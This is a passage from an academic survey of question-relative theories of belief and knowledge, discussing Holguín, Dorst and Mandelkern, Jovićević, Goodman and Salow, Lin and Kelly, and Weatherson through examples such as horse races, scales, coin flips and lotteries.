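These judgements are hard to explain if belief is just a matter of being confident enough. Mandelkern points out that if the threshold for belief were below 50%, you could believe both a proposition and its negation. In the race, with a threshold of 40%, you would believe both that A will win and that A will lose. Holguín adds that a proposition can become more likely and yet harder to believe. Suppose news from the stables raises A's chance to 46% and B's to 50%. A's chances have improved, but you should no longer answer "A" when asked who will win, because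 that depends on how A compares with the other answers.

### Rules for choosing an answer

Isaac Levi had already proposed a rule of this kind in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). He thought that in deciding what to accept, we weigh the risk of error against the value of an informative answer. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, reduce his measure of how good it is to accept *p* to this formula:

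*P*(*p*) − *q* × *k*/*n*

Here *P*(*p*) is the probability of *p*, *n* is the number of complete answers to the question, and *k* is the number of them that *p* leaves open. The number *q*, between 0 and 1, measures how bold the person is. A complete answer is therefore worth leaving open only if its probability is greater than *q*/*n*. If *q* is 0.95, this cut-off is about 32% when the question is who will win, so you accept that A will. When the question is whether A will win, there are only two answers, so the cut-off rises to 47.5% and you accept that A will lose. Someone more cautious, with a *q* of 0.8, would leave every answer open on both questions.

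Dorst and Mandelkern object that Levi's formula ranks the worse answers badly. With *q* at 0.95 and the question whether A will win, "A will win" scores −0.025 while a contradiction scores 0. So "A will win and A won't win" comes out as the better guess. On their own account, a false guess is worth nothing, and a true guess is worth more the more answers it rules out. The expected value of guessing *p* is

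*P*(*p*) × *J*ʳ

where *r* is the proportion of complete answers that *p* rules out, and *J*, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser cares about being informative. A guess is reasonable if no other guess scores higher for some value of *J*. For the question of who will win, the scores are:

| Guess | Probability | *J* = 2 | *J* = 3 | *J* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 0.71 | 0.94 | 1.32 |
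| A or B | 73% | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| A, B or C | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As *J* increases, the best guess changes from "one of the three" to "A or B" and then to "A". "A or C" can never be best, because "A or B" is just as informative and more likely. When the question is whether A will win, "yes" and "no" are equally informative, so "no" is always the better guess.

Holguín's rule uses only the order of the probabilities. A guess is rational if every complete answer it includes is more likely than every complete answer it leaves out. You may think whatever follows from your guess together with what you are sure of. If you guess that A will win and are sure that A is the only grey horse, you may think that a grey will win. Like Dorst and Mandelkern's rule, this allows "A", "A or B" and "one of the three". It forbids you to think that the winner will be A or C while having no view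 on which, because that guess leaves out B, which is more likely than C.

Since the evidence allows several guesses, Holguín concludes that what you think is literally a choice, though not always a conscious one. Two people could have the same confidence in each horse and accept the same bets, yet one could think A will win while the other has no opinion.

The rules also differ about ties. Dorst and Mandelkern say you may guess that a fair coin will land heads. Levi's rule doesn't allow this, and neither does Holguín's as he states it, because tails is just as likely as heads.

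Holguín's questions have to cover every possibility, whereas Schaffer's need not. If a question could leave possibilities out, we could ask whether C, the least likely horse, will win or two plus two is five. "C will win" would be the best answer, and you could rationally think that C will win. So Holguín has in mind a dependence on how finely questions divide the possibilities.

### Jovićević's semantics and closure

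On Holguín's account, the evidence doesn't determine which of the permitted guesses a person makes. Jovićević gives a semantics in which a threshold *t*, which is at least 1, determines the guess. A person's evidence consists of the worlds it leaves open, their probabilities and a question. We first look for a complete answer that is more than *t* times as likely as every other. If there is one, it is the strongest thing she believes. If there isn't, we apply the same test to combinations of two complete answers, then three, and so on, ignoring any combination that leaves out an answer whose probability lies between those of two it includes. If no answer passes at any stage, she believes only what is true in every world her evidence leaves open.

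In the race, A is about 1.6 times as likely to win as B, and A is about 1.2 times as likely to lose as to win. So if *t* is 1.2, you believe that A will win when the question is who will win, and that A will lose when the question is whether A will win. If *t* is 1.5, you still have the first belief but not the second.

No value of *t* makes "A or B will win" the strongest thing you believe. Jovićević sees it as an advantage that the semantics doesn't separate equally likely answers, and B and C are very nearly equally likely. Dorst and Mandelkern allow "A or B" in such cases but think people tend to avoid it because "A or C" is almost as good a guess.

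However, the semantics is too restrictive in another case, which Jovićević discusses. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the question is on which toss this will happen. Each toss is twice as likely to be the answer as the next. If *t* is below 2, you believe it will be the first toss, and otherwise you have no view. You can never believe just that it will be one of the first twenty, although this is almost certain. Jovićević replies that you can believe this in answer to a different question, whether the coin will land heads within twenty tosses, and that it would be a misleading answer to the original one. But if someone asks when the coin will land heads, "some time in the first twenty tosses, I think" seems a good answer.

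On this semantics, belief satisfies both closure principles as long as the question stays the same, because everything you believe is true throughout a single set of worlds. This explains why it sounds bad to say "I think Ann will be there and I think Bill will be there, but I don't think they both will." Mandelkern notes that it sounds fine to say there is a good chance Ann will be there and a good chance Bill will be there, but not a good chance they both will, which suggests that thinking something isn't just assigning it a high probability.

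When the question changes, both principles fail. Each of the three horses will more likely lose than win. So if we ask about them one at a time, you can think that A will lose, that B will lose and that C will lose, but you can't think that they will all lose. For single-premise closure, suppose that B and C come from the same stable and A from another. Asked which horse will win, you say "A", and asked which stable will win, you name the other one. (Holguín's example is James Bond, who is more likely to be in London than in any other city but more likely to be in Germany than in Britain.)

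Nobody would say "I think A will win, but I think the other stable will," yet if "think" can shift with the question, this sentence should have a true reading. Holguín replies that we often miss such readings. "Ann can speak Finnish, but she can only speak English" sounds contradictory, even if Ann is able to learn Finnish and currently speaks only English. He adds that everyone has to explain why each answer about Bond is acceptable on its own. Both replies are fair, but neither explains why we can't hear the shift.

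In an earlier version of the paper, Jovićević describes a failure of closure that arises even when the question stays the same. Alice and Bob roll a fair die. Alice wins if it lands on 1 to 4, and Bob wins otherwise. If the question is who will win, you can think that Alice will. You can also think that if the die lands above 3, Bob will win, since he wins on two of those three numbers. But you shouldn't conclude that the die won't land above 3, because the chance that it will is one half. This doesn't contradict the result about closure within a question, because on this account, believing the conditional means believing that Bob will win *on the supposition* that the die lands above 3. That isn't the same as ruling out the worlds in which it lands above 3 and Alice wins.

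### When a true answer is enough for knowledge

Nobody would say you know that A will win the race, but Holguín (2021) argues in *Knowledge by Constraint* that in some contexts a person with evidence no better than yours counts as knowing. Suppose Peggy and Pete have each bought an answer sheet for a history exam from Roger, a teaching assistant, and memorised it. Just before the exam, Roger tells them that one of the sheets is for the wrong exam, but he doesn't know which. The sheets disagree on every question. The first question is what year the Berlin Wall fell. Peggy's sheet has 1989 and Pete's has 1991.

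Peggy can say "If my answer sheet is good, I know the answer to this question", or "One of us knows the answer." When Roger finds out that her sheet was the good one, he can say that Peggy knows the answer. Yet she thinks there is only a 50% chance that the answer is 1989. With a thousand students, a thousand different sheets and a thousand options, the chance would be one in a thousand, and these remarks would sound just as natural.

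Holguín's explanation is that the context supplies a yes-or-no question, which he calls a constraint. Here it is whether Peggy's answers are good. Let *K* be the set of worlds compatible with what she knows in the ordinary sense, and *C* the true answer to the constraint. His first proposal is that "she knows that *p*" is true if and only if

*K* ∩ *C* ⊆ *p*

Peggy knows in the ordinary sense that if her sheet is good, the answer is 1989. Her sheet is good, so the answer is 1989 in all the remaining worlds. The formula looks like Schaffer and Szabó's, but *C* depends on which answer to the constraint is true. This is why Peggy can say there is a 50% chance she knows the answer. If the context included the assumption that her sheet was good, the chance would be 100%.

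As it stands, this makes knowledge too easy, because for almost any truth there is some constraint on which a person knows it. Peggy knows that if the answer is 1989, then she has the good sheet, so if the constraint is whether the answer is 1989, she should count as knowing who has the good sheet. But "Peggy knows who has the good answers" sounds false. Holguín therefore adds that to know that *p*, a person has to *think* that *p*, and suggests that what she thinks is her best guess. Peggy gives 1989 a probability of one half and each of the other three options one sixth, so 1989 is her best guess. But she has no best guess about who has the good sheet, since she and Pete are equally likely to have it. This explanation requires that she not break the tie. If she could guess that she has the good sheet, as Dorst and Mandelkern's rule allows, she could count as knowing that she does.

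Peggy might only mean that if her sheet is good, she can give the right answer. Holguín replies that people also talk this way outside exams. If a boss has given one of two employees the wrong room number for a meeting, either can say "I might know where to go." But here too we could replace "know where to go" with "be able to get to the right place". Holguín has a better reply to the suggestion that Peggy only knows the conditional "if my sheet is good, the answer is 1989". Peggy can also say "If Pete doesn't know the answer, I do", which doesn't report knowledge of a conditional in the same way.

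### Is this just guessing?

Jason Stanley, Jennifer Nagel and Timothy Williamson have suggested that people sometimes say "I think" to soften an assertion rather than to report a state of mind. Holguín answers that "I think" can soften an assertion precisely because thinking requires so little evidence. Besides, "she thinks A will win" reports what someone else thinks and doesn't soften anything.

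It is harder to say what this state of mind does. Holguín accepts that someone who thinks A will win may be unwilling to assert it, rely on it when planning or bet on it at even odds. Two people who have the same confidence in every horse but think different things may differ in behaviour only in what they say they think. On Hoek's account, by contrast, beliefs guide decisions. So although Hoek and Holguín both say that belief depends on a question, they seem to be talking about different states.

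Holguín suggests that philosophers who study belief may really have been interested in being sure. In *Thinking and being sure*, Goodman and Holguín (2022) distinguish thinking something from being sure of it, and argue that the two bear on action in quite different ways.

In Jovićević's semantics, people weakly believe whatever they know, but they can also weakly believe something while knowing that they don't know it, as you do before the race. If A wins, your weak belief was reasonable and true, but you still didn't know that A would win. Peggy's case doesn't change this. Holguín himself allows that knowledge in the ordinary sense may still require justification and high confidence, and that this may be the kind of knowledge epistemologists care about.

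The objection is right that weak belief is not the state philosophers usually have in mind when they say that knowledge requires belief. The race shows that what you *think* depends on the question, but you aren't sure whether A will win, whichever question you are asked. To show that firm belief also depends on the question, we need cases with much stronger evidence, such as Goodman and Salow's coins, where a belief has to reach a high threshold of probability.

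## Deriving knowledge from the probabilities of answers

Someone who steps on a scale seems to learn roughly what she weighs, even though scales sometimes go badly wrong. Many philosophers doubt that this is knowledge, because they think evidence that leaves room for error can only make something probable. Goodman and Salow argue that such evidence can give us knowledge, and that we can work out what a person knows from how probable her evidence makes each answer to a question.

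Their theory explains knowledge and belief by how normal various possibilities are, and then explains normality by the probabilities of answers.

### Evidence and normality

Goodman and Salow (2022), in *Epistemology Normalized*, begin with Bjorn, whose cheap digital scale reads 175.4 pounds. His evidence consists of the things he can take as his starting points. It includes the reading but not his weight, so it leaves every weight open. These possibilities are not equally normal, though. The further his weight is from the reading, the less normal his situation is. (Goodman and Salow use the word "normal" because earlier writers did, and they are happy for readers to substitute "plausible".)

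Only some differences in normality are big enough for Bjorn to rule a possibility out, so the theory needs two relations. One possibility can be *at least as normal* as another, and it can be *sufficiently more normal*. In a simple model, one weight is sufficiently more normal than another if it is at least a pound closer to the reading.

A rational person's beliefs rule out a possibility if her evidence leaves open another that is sufficiently more normal. The most normal possibility for Bjorn is that the scale is exactly right and he weighs 175.4 pounds. Possibilities in which he weighs at least a pound more or less than that are sufficiently less normal, so he believes that he weighs between 174.4 and 176.4 pounds.

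What he believes depends only on his evidence, but what he knows also depends on his actual weight, since knowledge can't rule out the truth. Goodman and Salow offer two rules for knowledge, inspired by Stalnaker and Williamson:

- *The Stalnaker rule.* A person's knowledge leaves open whatever her beliefs leave open, together with every possibility compatible with her evidence that is at least as normal as the actual one.
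- *The Williamson rule.* Her knowledge also leaves open the possibilities that are less normal than the actual one but not sufficiently less normal.

The rules agree when the scale is exactly right but not when it is wrong:

| Bjorn's actual weight | He believes his weight is | He knows it is (Stalnaker rule) | He knows it is (Williamson rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175.4 | 174.4 to 176.4 | 174.4 to 176.4 | 174.4 to 176.4 |
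| 175.9 | 174.4 to 176.4 | 174.4 to 176.4 | 173.9 to 176.9 |
| 177.4 | 174.4 to 176.4 | 173.4 to 177.4 | 172.4 to 178.4 |

In the last row, Bjorn's belief is false, but he still knows something about his weight. Under the Stalnaker rule, he knows that he weighs at most 177.4 pounds, his exact weight. Williamson thinks knowledge requires a margin for error, which would rule out knowing anything that close to being false. The Stalnaker rule suits philosophers who think that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Most of Goodman and Salow's results hold under either rule.

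Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that some justified true beliefs are not knowledge, and both rules explain why. Suppose again that Bjorn weighs 177.4 pounds. He believes that he weighs between 174.4 and 176.4, so he also believes that his weight is either in that range or exactly 177.4. This second belief is justified and happens to be true, but he doesn't know it. A weight of 177 is more normal than his actual weight, so he can't rule it out.

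The theory is an idealisation. As on the standard picture, a person believes whatever is true in every possibility that her beliefs leave open. So the theory isn't meant to explain how Joe could fail to work out how many eggs he has.

### From probability to normality

Goodman and Salow use the probabilities of answers to a question *Q* to compare how normal possibilities are. A possibility *w* is at least as normal as *v* if the answer to *Q* that is true in *w* is at least as probable, given the evidence, as the one that is true in *v*. They compare answers rather than the possibilities themselves because the probability of a possibility depends on how much detail we include when we describe it. With enough detail, all the possibilities may be equally improbable.

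To define the other relation, they let τ(*w*), the typicality of *w*, be the probability that things are no more normal than they are in *w*. Then *w* is sufficiently more normal than *v* if *w* is at least as normal as *v* and

1 − τ(*v*)/τ(*w*) ≥ *t*

where *t* is the threshold. The left-hand side is the probability that things are more normal than in *v*, on the assumption that they are no more normal than in *w*.

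To find what a person believes, we list the answers from most to least probable and take them in order, with equally probable answers taken together, until their total probability reaches *t*. She believes that one of these answers is true, along with anything that follows from this and her evidence. If the true answer is one of the most probable, she also knows all of this.

In the earlier example, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the question is which flip that will be. The probability is 1/2 for the first flip, 1/4 for the second, and so on. The first six flips have a total probability of 63/64, or 98.4 per cent, and the first seven 127/128, or 99.2 per cent. So if the threshold is 99 per cent, you believe that the coin will land heads within seven flips.

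What you know depends on when the coin first lands heads. If it lands heads on the first flip, you know that it will land heads within seven flips. If it first lands heads on the third, you still know this on the Stalnaker rule, but on the Williamson rule you know only that it will land heads within nine. If it first lands heads on the tenth, your belief is false, and you know only that it will land heads within ten flips (Stalnaker) or sixteen (Williamson).

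A simpler theory, called Lockean after John Locke, is that you believe anything whose probability reaches the threshold. Goodman and Salow point out in *Belief revision normalized* that this gives odd results. You would believe that the coin will land heads within seven flips, and that it won't land heads for the first time on the seventh, since each is 99.2 per cent likely. But you wouldn't believe that it will land heads within six. Under Goodman and Salow's own rule, a belief's probability must reach the threshold, but that isn't enough.

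Bayesian statisticians use much the same rule to summarise a probability distribution by a range of values. When a question has a continuum of answers, such as "how much does Bjorn weigh?", each exact answer has a probability of zero, so Goodman and Salow rank the answers by probability density, the height of the probability curve. If this is a bell curve centred on the reading and the threshold is about .954, Bjorn believes that his weight is within two standard deviations of the reading.

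The shape of a probability density curve depends on how we measure the quantity. Suppose a radioactive atom takes a year to decay on average. If we measure the time in years, the curve is highest at zero, so nobody could believe that the atom won't decay in the next second. Goodman and Salow think people can believe this, so they measure the time by its order of magnitude, which puts the peak of the curve at one year. What people believe therefore depends on how we measure the quantity as well as on the question.

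### Why the rule needs a question

Goodman and Salow show why we can't just use the finest question available. In their example, the probability that your computer will turn on, given your evidence, is .99999. If it does turn on, it will display a random ten-digit number. Surely you can believe that it will turn on.

Suppose the question is what, if anything, the computer will display. The probability that the computer is broken and the screen will stay blank is 1 in 100,000, and the probability of any particular number is about 1 in 10 billion. A blank screen is therefore the most likely answer, so we include it first. Its probability is far below the threshold, so we must add the numbers, and because they are all equally probable, we must add all of them. This rules out no answer, so you have no view on whether the computer will turn on. If the question is instead whether the computer will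 turn on, "yes" has a probability of .99999, and you believe it.

Goodman and Salow (2023) give another example in *Belief Revision from Probability*. You are going to flip a fair coin 100 times, and it seems you can believe that it won't land heads more than 90 times. But every sequence of heads and tails is equally probable, so if the question is which sequence will occur, you have no view about the number of heads. If the question is how many heads there will be, you can believe that there won't be more than 90, even if the probability threshold for belief is very high.

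These cases show that we have to group possibilities before we compare their probabilities, but they don't yet show that the grouping should change from one conversation to another. A critic could hope to find one grouping of the computer's displays, and one of the sequences of flips, that are right whatever question anyone is asking.

The three-horse race makes this harder to believe. With a threshold of .7, the rule gives these results:

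| Question | Answers in order of probability | What you believe |
|---|---|---|
| Who will win? | A (45%), B (28%), C (27%) | A or B will win |
| Will B win? | No (72%), yes (28%) | B will lose |
| Will C win? | No (73%), yes (27%) | C will lose |

When the question is who will win, you leave it open that B will, but when the question is just whether B will win, you believe that it will lose. Neither way of grouping the results seems right for every purpose. Because of the threshold, you don't believe that A will win, whatever the question is. Holguín's rule does allow you to think that A will win, but Goodman and Salow prefer to see his theory as an account of a weaker kind of belief, not as a competitor to theirs.

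The question can also affect what you know when it doesn't affect what you believe. Suppose that B won. You believed that C would lose, whether the question was who would win or whether C would win. When the question was whether C would win, the true answer was the more probable one, so you knew that C would lose. When the question was who would win, you knew this on the Stalnaker rule but not on the Williamson rule, because B's winning was not sufficiently more normal than C's. Given that the winner is someone no more likely to win than B, it is either B or C, and the probability that it is B is only 51 per cent.

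### Ten coins and five questions

Goodman and Salow calculate what someone would believe, relative to each of five questions, before the ten people each toss a coin until it lands heads. The table gives the ranges she leaves open for the total number of tails and for the number of flips until every coin has landed heads. The last column shows whether she leaves open that all ten coins will land heads on the same flip.

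| Question | Likeliest answer | Threshold | Total tails | Flips until over | All end together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What will the exact outcome be? | All land heads first time | .75 | 0–13 | 1–14 | Maybe |
| | | .95 | 0–18 | 1–19 | Maybe |
| How many coins will take how many flips? | Six take 1, three take 2, one takes 3 | .75 | 1–15 | 2–8 | No |
| | | .95 | 0–22 | 1–12 | Maybe |
| How many tails in total? | 8 or 9 | .75 | 5–14 | 2–15 | Maybe |
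| | | .95 | 2–18 | 2–19 | Maybe |
| How long until it is over? | 4 flips | .75 | 2–50 | 3–6 | Maybe |
| | | .95 | 1–70 | 2–8 | Maybe |
| How many will end together? | 5 | .75 | 3 or more | 2 or more | No |
| | | .95 | 2 or more | 2 or more | No |

(Goodman and Salow's own table has 1 instead of 2 as the minimum number of flips when the question is the total number of tails. This must be a slip, because if every coin lands heads first time there are no tails at all.)

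A coarse question tends to give a person more beliefs about its own topic and fewer about other topics. With a threshold of .75, she believes that the experiment will last from three to six flips if the question is how long it will last. If the question is the exact outcome, she leaves open any length from one to fourteen flips. But when the question is how long it will last, she leaves open as many as 50 tails.

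Both effects have the same explanation. A coarse question puts many possibilities into each answer, so a few answers are enough to reach the threshold. But those answers include some very strange possibilities. "Six flips" is a fairly probable answer, and it could be true because every coin landed tails five times in a row, which makes 50 tails. Since possibilities with the same answer are equally normal, she can't rule this one out.

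A finer question doesn't always mean fewer beliefs, even about the number of tails. At the .75 threshold, someone considering the exact outcome rules out 14 tails, while someone considering the total doesn't. But no question in the table gives a person the narrowest range for everything. In *Prefaces, Knowledge, and Questions*, Hong accepts the more general conclusion that we do not know much in any given context.

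### Can normality do without questions?

Suppose Bjorn also takes his temperature, and the thermometer reads 98.6°F. If the scale is badly wrong but the thermometer is accurate, he should still know roughly what his temperature is, and likewise for his weight if the thermometer is badly wrong but the scale is accurate.

This is impossible if there is a single order of normality, because one of the two malfunctions must be at least as normal as the other. Suppose the scale's malfunction is at least as normal as the thermometer's. Then when the thermometer is wrong, Bjorn can't rule out that the scale is wrong instead, so he doesn't know what he weighs. As Goodman and Salow point out, something is nearly always going wrong somewhere, so this result would threaten much of what we think we know.

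The question-relative theory avoids this by using a different order for each question. When we ask how much Bjorn weighs, we treat possibilities as equally normal if they agree about his weight, however badly the thermometer is working. When we ask about his temperature, we likewise ignore how badly the scale is working.

Another solution doesn't involve questions. On this view, one possibility is at least as normal as another only if it is at least as normal in every respect. A situation with a faulty scale and one with a faulty thermometer are then incomparable, and on the Stalnaker rule Bjorn can, in either situation, rule out the other. He can therefore know about his weight and his temperature at the same time, whatever question is being asked.

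So knowledge could depend on normality without depending on a question. The argument that it depends on a question also requires normality to come from probability. The main reason Goodman and Salow give for deriving normality from probability is that it guarantees that whatever we know is highly probable. On the rival theory, someone who knows a hundred independent things can know all of them together, even if it is improbable that they are all true. In *Epistemology Normalized*, Goodman and Salow don't choose between the two theories.

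### Ratios instead of totals

Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, also make belief relative to a question, but they use the ratios between the probabilities of its answers, as Levi had proposed in 1996. Under their rule, you reject an answer if some other answer is more than a certain number of times as probable. They want people to be able to reason directly with their beliefs, without going back to the probabilities each time they learn something. Ratios suit this purpose because they stay the same between the remaining answers when new evidence only eliminates one answer.

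The two rules often agree. When the question is which flip of a coin will be the first to land heads, the first flip is 64 times as probable as the seventh and 128 times as probable as the eighth. With the ratio set at 100, you believe that the coin will land heads within seven flips. You believe the same on Goodman and Salow's rule with a threshold of .99.

But the ratio rule doesn't guarantee that your beliefs are probable. If the question is what the computer will display, a blank screen is about 100,000 times as probable as any particular number. With the ratio still at 100, you rule out every number and believe the computer won't turn on, although the probability of that is 1 in 100,000.

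The numbers don't have to be so extreme. Goodman and Salow describe a deck of cards that is 90 per cent likely to be an ordinary one and 10 per cent likely to consist of 52 aces of spades. The question is whether the deck is ordinary and which card you will draw. Each answer on which the deck is ordinary has a probability of about 1.7 per cent, so the trick deck is nearly six times as probable as any other answer. If a ratio of 5 is enough for belief, you believe that you have the trick deck.

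A defender of the ratio rule could insist on a coarser question, such as whether the deck is ordinary. This gives the right result, but the rule then depends heavily on people asking the right questions. Goodman and Salow's theory depends on this too, but its mistakes are less serious. If the question is too fine, you have too few beliefs on their theory, while on the ratio rule you can believe something that is almost certainly false.

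### Alice's 999 tickets

Goodman and Salow's rule has a strange consequence of its own, which they discuss in a footnote. Alice holds 999 tickets in a fair lottery, and each of a million other people holds 1,000. If the question is who will win and the threshold is .99, we start with the million others, who are tied as the most likely winners. Together they have almost all the probability, so we stop before reaching Alice. You therefore believe that Alice will lose, and if she does lose, you know it. But you have no such belief about anyone else, although each of them has almost the same chance of winning as Alice.

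Alice is the only person with 999 tickets, so if the question were how many tickets the winner holds, it would be reasonable to rule out 999. That may make this result seem less bad. But suppose we add Bob, who holds 1,001 tickets, which is just as unusual. When the question is who will win, you know that Alice will lose but not that Bob will.

Goodman and Salow suggest adding the condition that one possibility is sufficiently more normal than another only if its answer is many times as probable. With a threshold of .99, it has to be at least 100 times as probable. Nobody is 100 times as likely to win as Alice, so you no longer rule her out. You still believe that a coin will land heads within seven flips, since the first heads is 128 times as likely to come on the first flip as on the eighth.

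The drawback is that we can no longer find out what someone believes just by adding up probabilities until we reach the threshold, because she will often believe less than this method implies. For the ten coins, with a threshold of .75 and the total number of tails as the question, she would leave open anything from 3 to 17 tails instead of 5 to 14. In 2021 Goodman and Salow said they found the stronger condition more attractive. In *Belief revision normalized*, they are ambivalent about a similar proposal by Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, because it gives up the simple rule for belief.

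### Yes-or-no questions and Gettier cases

A more serious problem arises when the question is just whether *p* is true. If the threshold is above one half and *p* is probable enough to reach it, "yes" is the most probable answer. If *p* is also true, the person knows it, so knowledge becomes only true belief with a high enough probability.

This seems to make knowledge too easy to get. Suppose you have one of a thousand tickets in a fair lottery. If the question is which ticket will win, every answer is equally probable and you have no view. But if the question is whether your ticket will win, then with a threshold of .99 you believe that it won't, and you know this unless it does win. Lewis, like many philosophers, thinks that nobody can know this just from the odds.

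Gettier cases raise the same problem, as in an example that Lin and Kelly take from Keith Lehrer. You know that at most one of your two friends, Nogot and Havit, owns a Ford. Nogot shows you some car keys and his driver's licence, but he is pretending to own a Ford. The Ford owner is actually Havit. You have a justified true belief that one of them owns a Ford, but it isn't knowledge, because all your evidence is about Nogot.

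Suppose that, on your evidence, the probability is 90 per cent that Nogot owns a Ford, 6 per cent that neither he nor Havit does and 4 per cent that Havit does, and that the threshold is 90 per cent. In fact, Havit owns one. If the question is which of them, if either, owns a Ford, you believe that Nogot does. The true answer is the least probable, so every other possibility is at least as normal as the actual one. You therefore can't rule out that neither owns a Ford, so you don't know that one of them does, which is the right result. But if the question is whether either of them owns a Ford, "yes" has a probability of 94 per cent and is true, so on this theory you know it.

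Even when the question is the finer one of which man owns a Ford, the Stalnaker rule implies that you know one of them does if it is a little more probable that Havit owns one than that neither does. The Williamson rule avoids this, because the two possibilities are too close in normality for you to rule out the less normal one. Goodman and Salow discuss a similar case with a stopped clock, and regard it as an important but not decisive reason to require a margin for error.

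A margin for error doesn't help with the yes-or-no question, because "yes" is the most probable answer and both rules count it as knowledge. Goodman and Salow suggest that anyone who finds this objectionable could deny that a context ever supplies such a question. They also mention Holguín's view, based on cases like Peggy's, that knowledge really is this easy to get in some contexts.

Claiming that no context supplies a yes-or-no question would be awkward. When Goodman and Salow explain how you can believe that a coin won't land heads more than 90 times in 100 flips, one question they use is whether it will. They could get the same result by asking how many heads there will be. In the Ford case, too, they could ask which friend owns one, or more generally ask a question that separates the ordinary ways for *p* to be true from the flukes. But people often ask only whether something is true.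 If somebody asks "Does either of them own a Ford?" and everyone tries to answer, that seems to be the question under discussion, and Goodman and Salow would need to explain why knowledge doesn't depend on it.

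## Whose question counts, and what fixes it

People discussing what somebody knows may have different questions in mind, and that person may have yet another. Take Mary, the detective who can tell that Peter robbed the safe but not what he took. A police officer is asking who the thief was, an insurer is asking what is missing, and Mary may be wondering where Peter is hiding. If Mary can know that Peter stole the rubies relative to one question but not another, we need to know which question counts.

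There are four main candidates:

- *The ascriber's conversation.* "Mary knows that Peter stole the rubies" can be true when the officer says it and false when the insurer does.
- *The subject's inquiry.* What matters is what Mary is trying to find out, whoever is talking about her.
- *The subject's decision.* What matters is what Mary has to settle in order to choose what to do.
- *The words of the ascription.* "Mary knows who stole the rubies" contains a question, so perhaps we needn't look anywhere else.

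Weatherson, in *Questioning Contextualism* (2006), sorts theories by whose situation matters when B says that A knows something and C judges whether B is right. On Type A views, A's situation matters, and these include theories that appeal to A's inquiry or decision. On Type B views, B's situation matters, and these include theories that appeal to B's conversation. On Type C views, which John MacFarlane has defended, C's situation matters, so what B said can be true for one judge and false for another.

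This scheme leaves out the words of the report, because if they stated the whole question, it would make no difference who was speaking or judging. But reports rarely state the whole question. "Mary knows that Peter stole the rubies" contains no question, though stress may hint at one. Aloni, Égré and de Jager, in *Knowing whether A or B*, treat even reports that spell out the options as sensitive to context.

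### The subject's inquiry and decisions

Weatherson's own view is Type A. In *Interests* (2024), he describes a game in which a player, Anisa, sees two sentences, one red and one blue. She picks a colour, says whether the sentence in that colour is true, and wins $50 if she is right. The red sentence is "Two plus two equals four", and the blue one is "The Battle of Agincourt was in 1415". Anisa read the date last night in a reliable book, and we would normally say that she knows it.

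In *Knowledge* (2024), Weatherson concludes that Anisa doesn't know the date while she is playing. If she did, she could ignore the possibility that the date is wrong, and calling the blue sentence true would be at least as good as calling the red one true. But calling the red one true is better, because even reliable books contain mistakes.

This argument assumes that someone who knows a possibility doesn't obtain may ignore it when she decides what to do. Weatherson supports the assumption with a puzzle from economics. Two ice-cream trucks each choose one of five spots along a beach, and customers go to the nearer truck. Wherever the other truck goes, the spot next to an end sells more than the end. Once the ends are ruled out for both trucks, the middle is the best choice wherever the other truck goes. So an owner who knows that her rival won't choose an end can choose the middle. Her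 reasoning would be fallacious if this knowledge weren't enough to let her ignore that possibility.

A critic could say that Anisa does know the date, and that she should choose red only because arithmetic is a safer bet. Weatherson thinks it is incoherent to say that someone knows something but shouldn't rely on it because it might be false. Such a claim does sound wrong, but the critic can avoid making it by talking only about which bet is safer, so the example isn't decisive.

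Even if Anisa isn't playing for money and is just wondering how likely it is that the book got the date right, she can't reason that the battle was in 1415, that the book says so, and that the book must therefore be correct. Yet she can take it for granted that people have mythologised the battle, even if that is less certain than the date. So her inquiry doesn't raise the standard of evidence for everything. Weatherson compares this to the rules of criminal trials in some jurisdictions, where evidence from an illegal search of one person's property is admissible when somebody else is on trial.

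In Hoek's theory of belief, a decision raises exactly those questions whose complete answers settle the value of every option. Hoek says that when Juliet reads the note, she faces the question of whose number ends in 6300, but Kipper and colleagues point out that by his own rule she doesn't. Someone else's number might also end in 6300, and it matters to Juliet whether that person or Romeo called. A complete list of people whose numbers end in 6300 doesn't settle this. Her decision instead raises the question of whether it was Romeo who called. The rule excludes many questions, but it doesn't single out one, since any finer question than this also settles the values.

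### What varies, the word or the knowledge

Weatherson's view implies that Anisa knows the date again when she stops playing and goes back to her book. This is a change in Anisa, so everybody should describe it the same way, whatever they are discussing. They should also agree that she would have known the date all along if she hadn't been playing.

If the ascriber's conversation supplies the question, "Mary knows that Peter stole the rubies" can go from true to false without any change in Mary, simply because the officer hands the phone to the insurer. Mary can still rule out other thieves but not other loot, and both men can agree on this without using the word "know". Only the application of the word has changed, much as a café stops being "nearby" when the speaker walks away from it. The insurer also cannot truly say that Mary would have known that Peter stole the rubies if nobody had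 asked what was missing, because his own question still governs the word when he talks about what would have happened.

This is also true on Schaffer's view, although he thinks "know" always expresses the same relation. The conversation determines which of Mary's many states of knowledge the sentence reports, but it doesn't change which ones she has.

The meaning of "knows" and whether the subject knows could both vary. Weatherson notes that the truth of a knowledge ascription might depend on the ascriber's interests as well as the subject's. He used to reject contextualism, but he no longer does in *Inquiry*, another chapter of the 2024 book.

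### A subject who has never considered the question

The ascriber's question causes no difficulty here, because the subject doesn't need to have heard it. The subject's own questions are more of a problem. Baltag, Boddy and Smets, in *Group Knowledge in Interrogative Epistemology*, develop an approach on which a person's agenda of questions limits what she can know, and she can learn only what bears on it. The driver who swerved to avoid a moose had never asked whether it was larger than a golf ball, but surely she knew that it was. Her agenda might have included the moose's size in some broader sense, but then it is hard to say what her agenda would exclude.

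Weatherson avoids the problem because, on his view, an inquiry can only prevent someone from knowing something. If she isn't asking anything that calls *p* into doubt, her inquiries don't affect whether she knows *p*. Hoek avoids it because he treats a belief as a disposition, which a person can have without ever facing a decision that would reveal it.

Sometimes we even report people as believing things about which they could not have asked. Blumberg and Lederman (2020), in *Revisionist reporting*, describe Pete, a tennis coach who thinks that every six-year-old can learn to play in ten lessons. He has never heard of Ann, who is six. Her aunt Jane, trying to persuade Ann's father to pay for lessons, says "Pete believes Ann can learn to play tennis in ten lessons." This seems true, and Blumberg and Lederman take it to be true. They propose that such a report adds the true answer to some question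 to what the person believes. If *B* is the set of worlds that Pete's beliefs leave open and *Q*(*w*) is the true answer to the question, the report that he believes *p* is true when

*B* ∩ *Q*(*w*) ⊆ *p*

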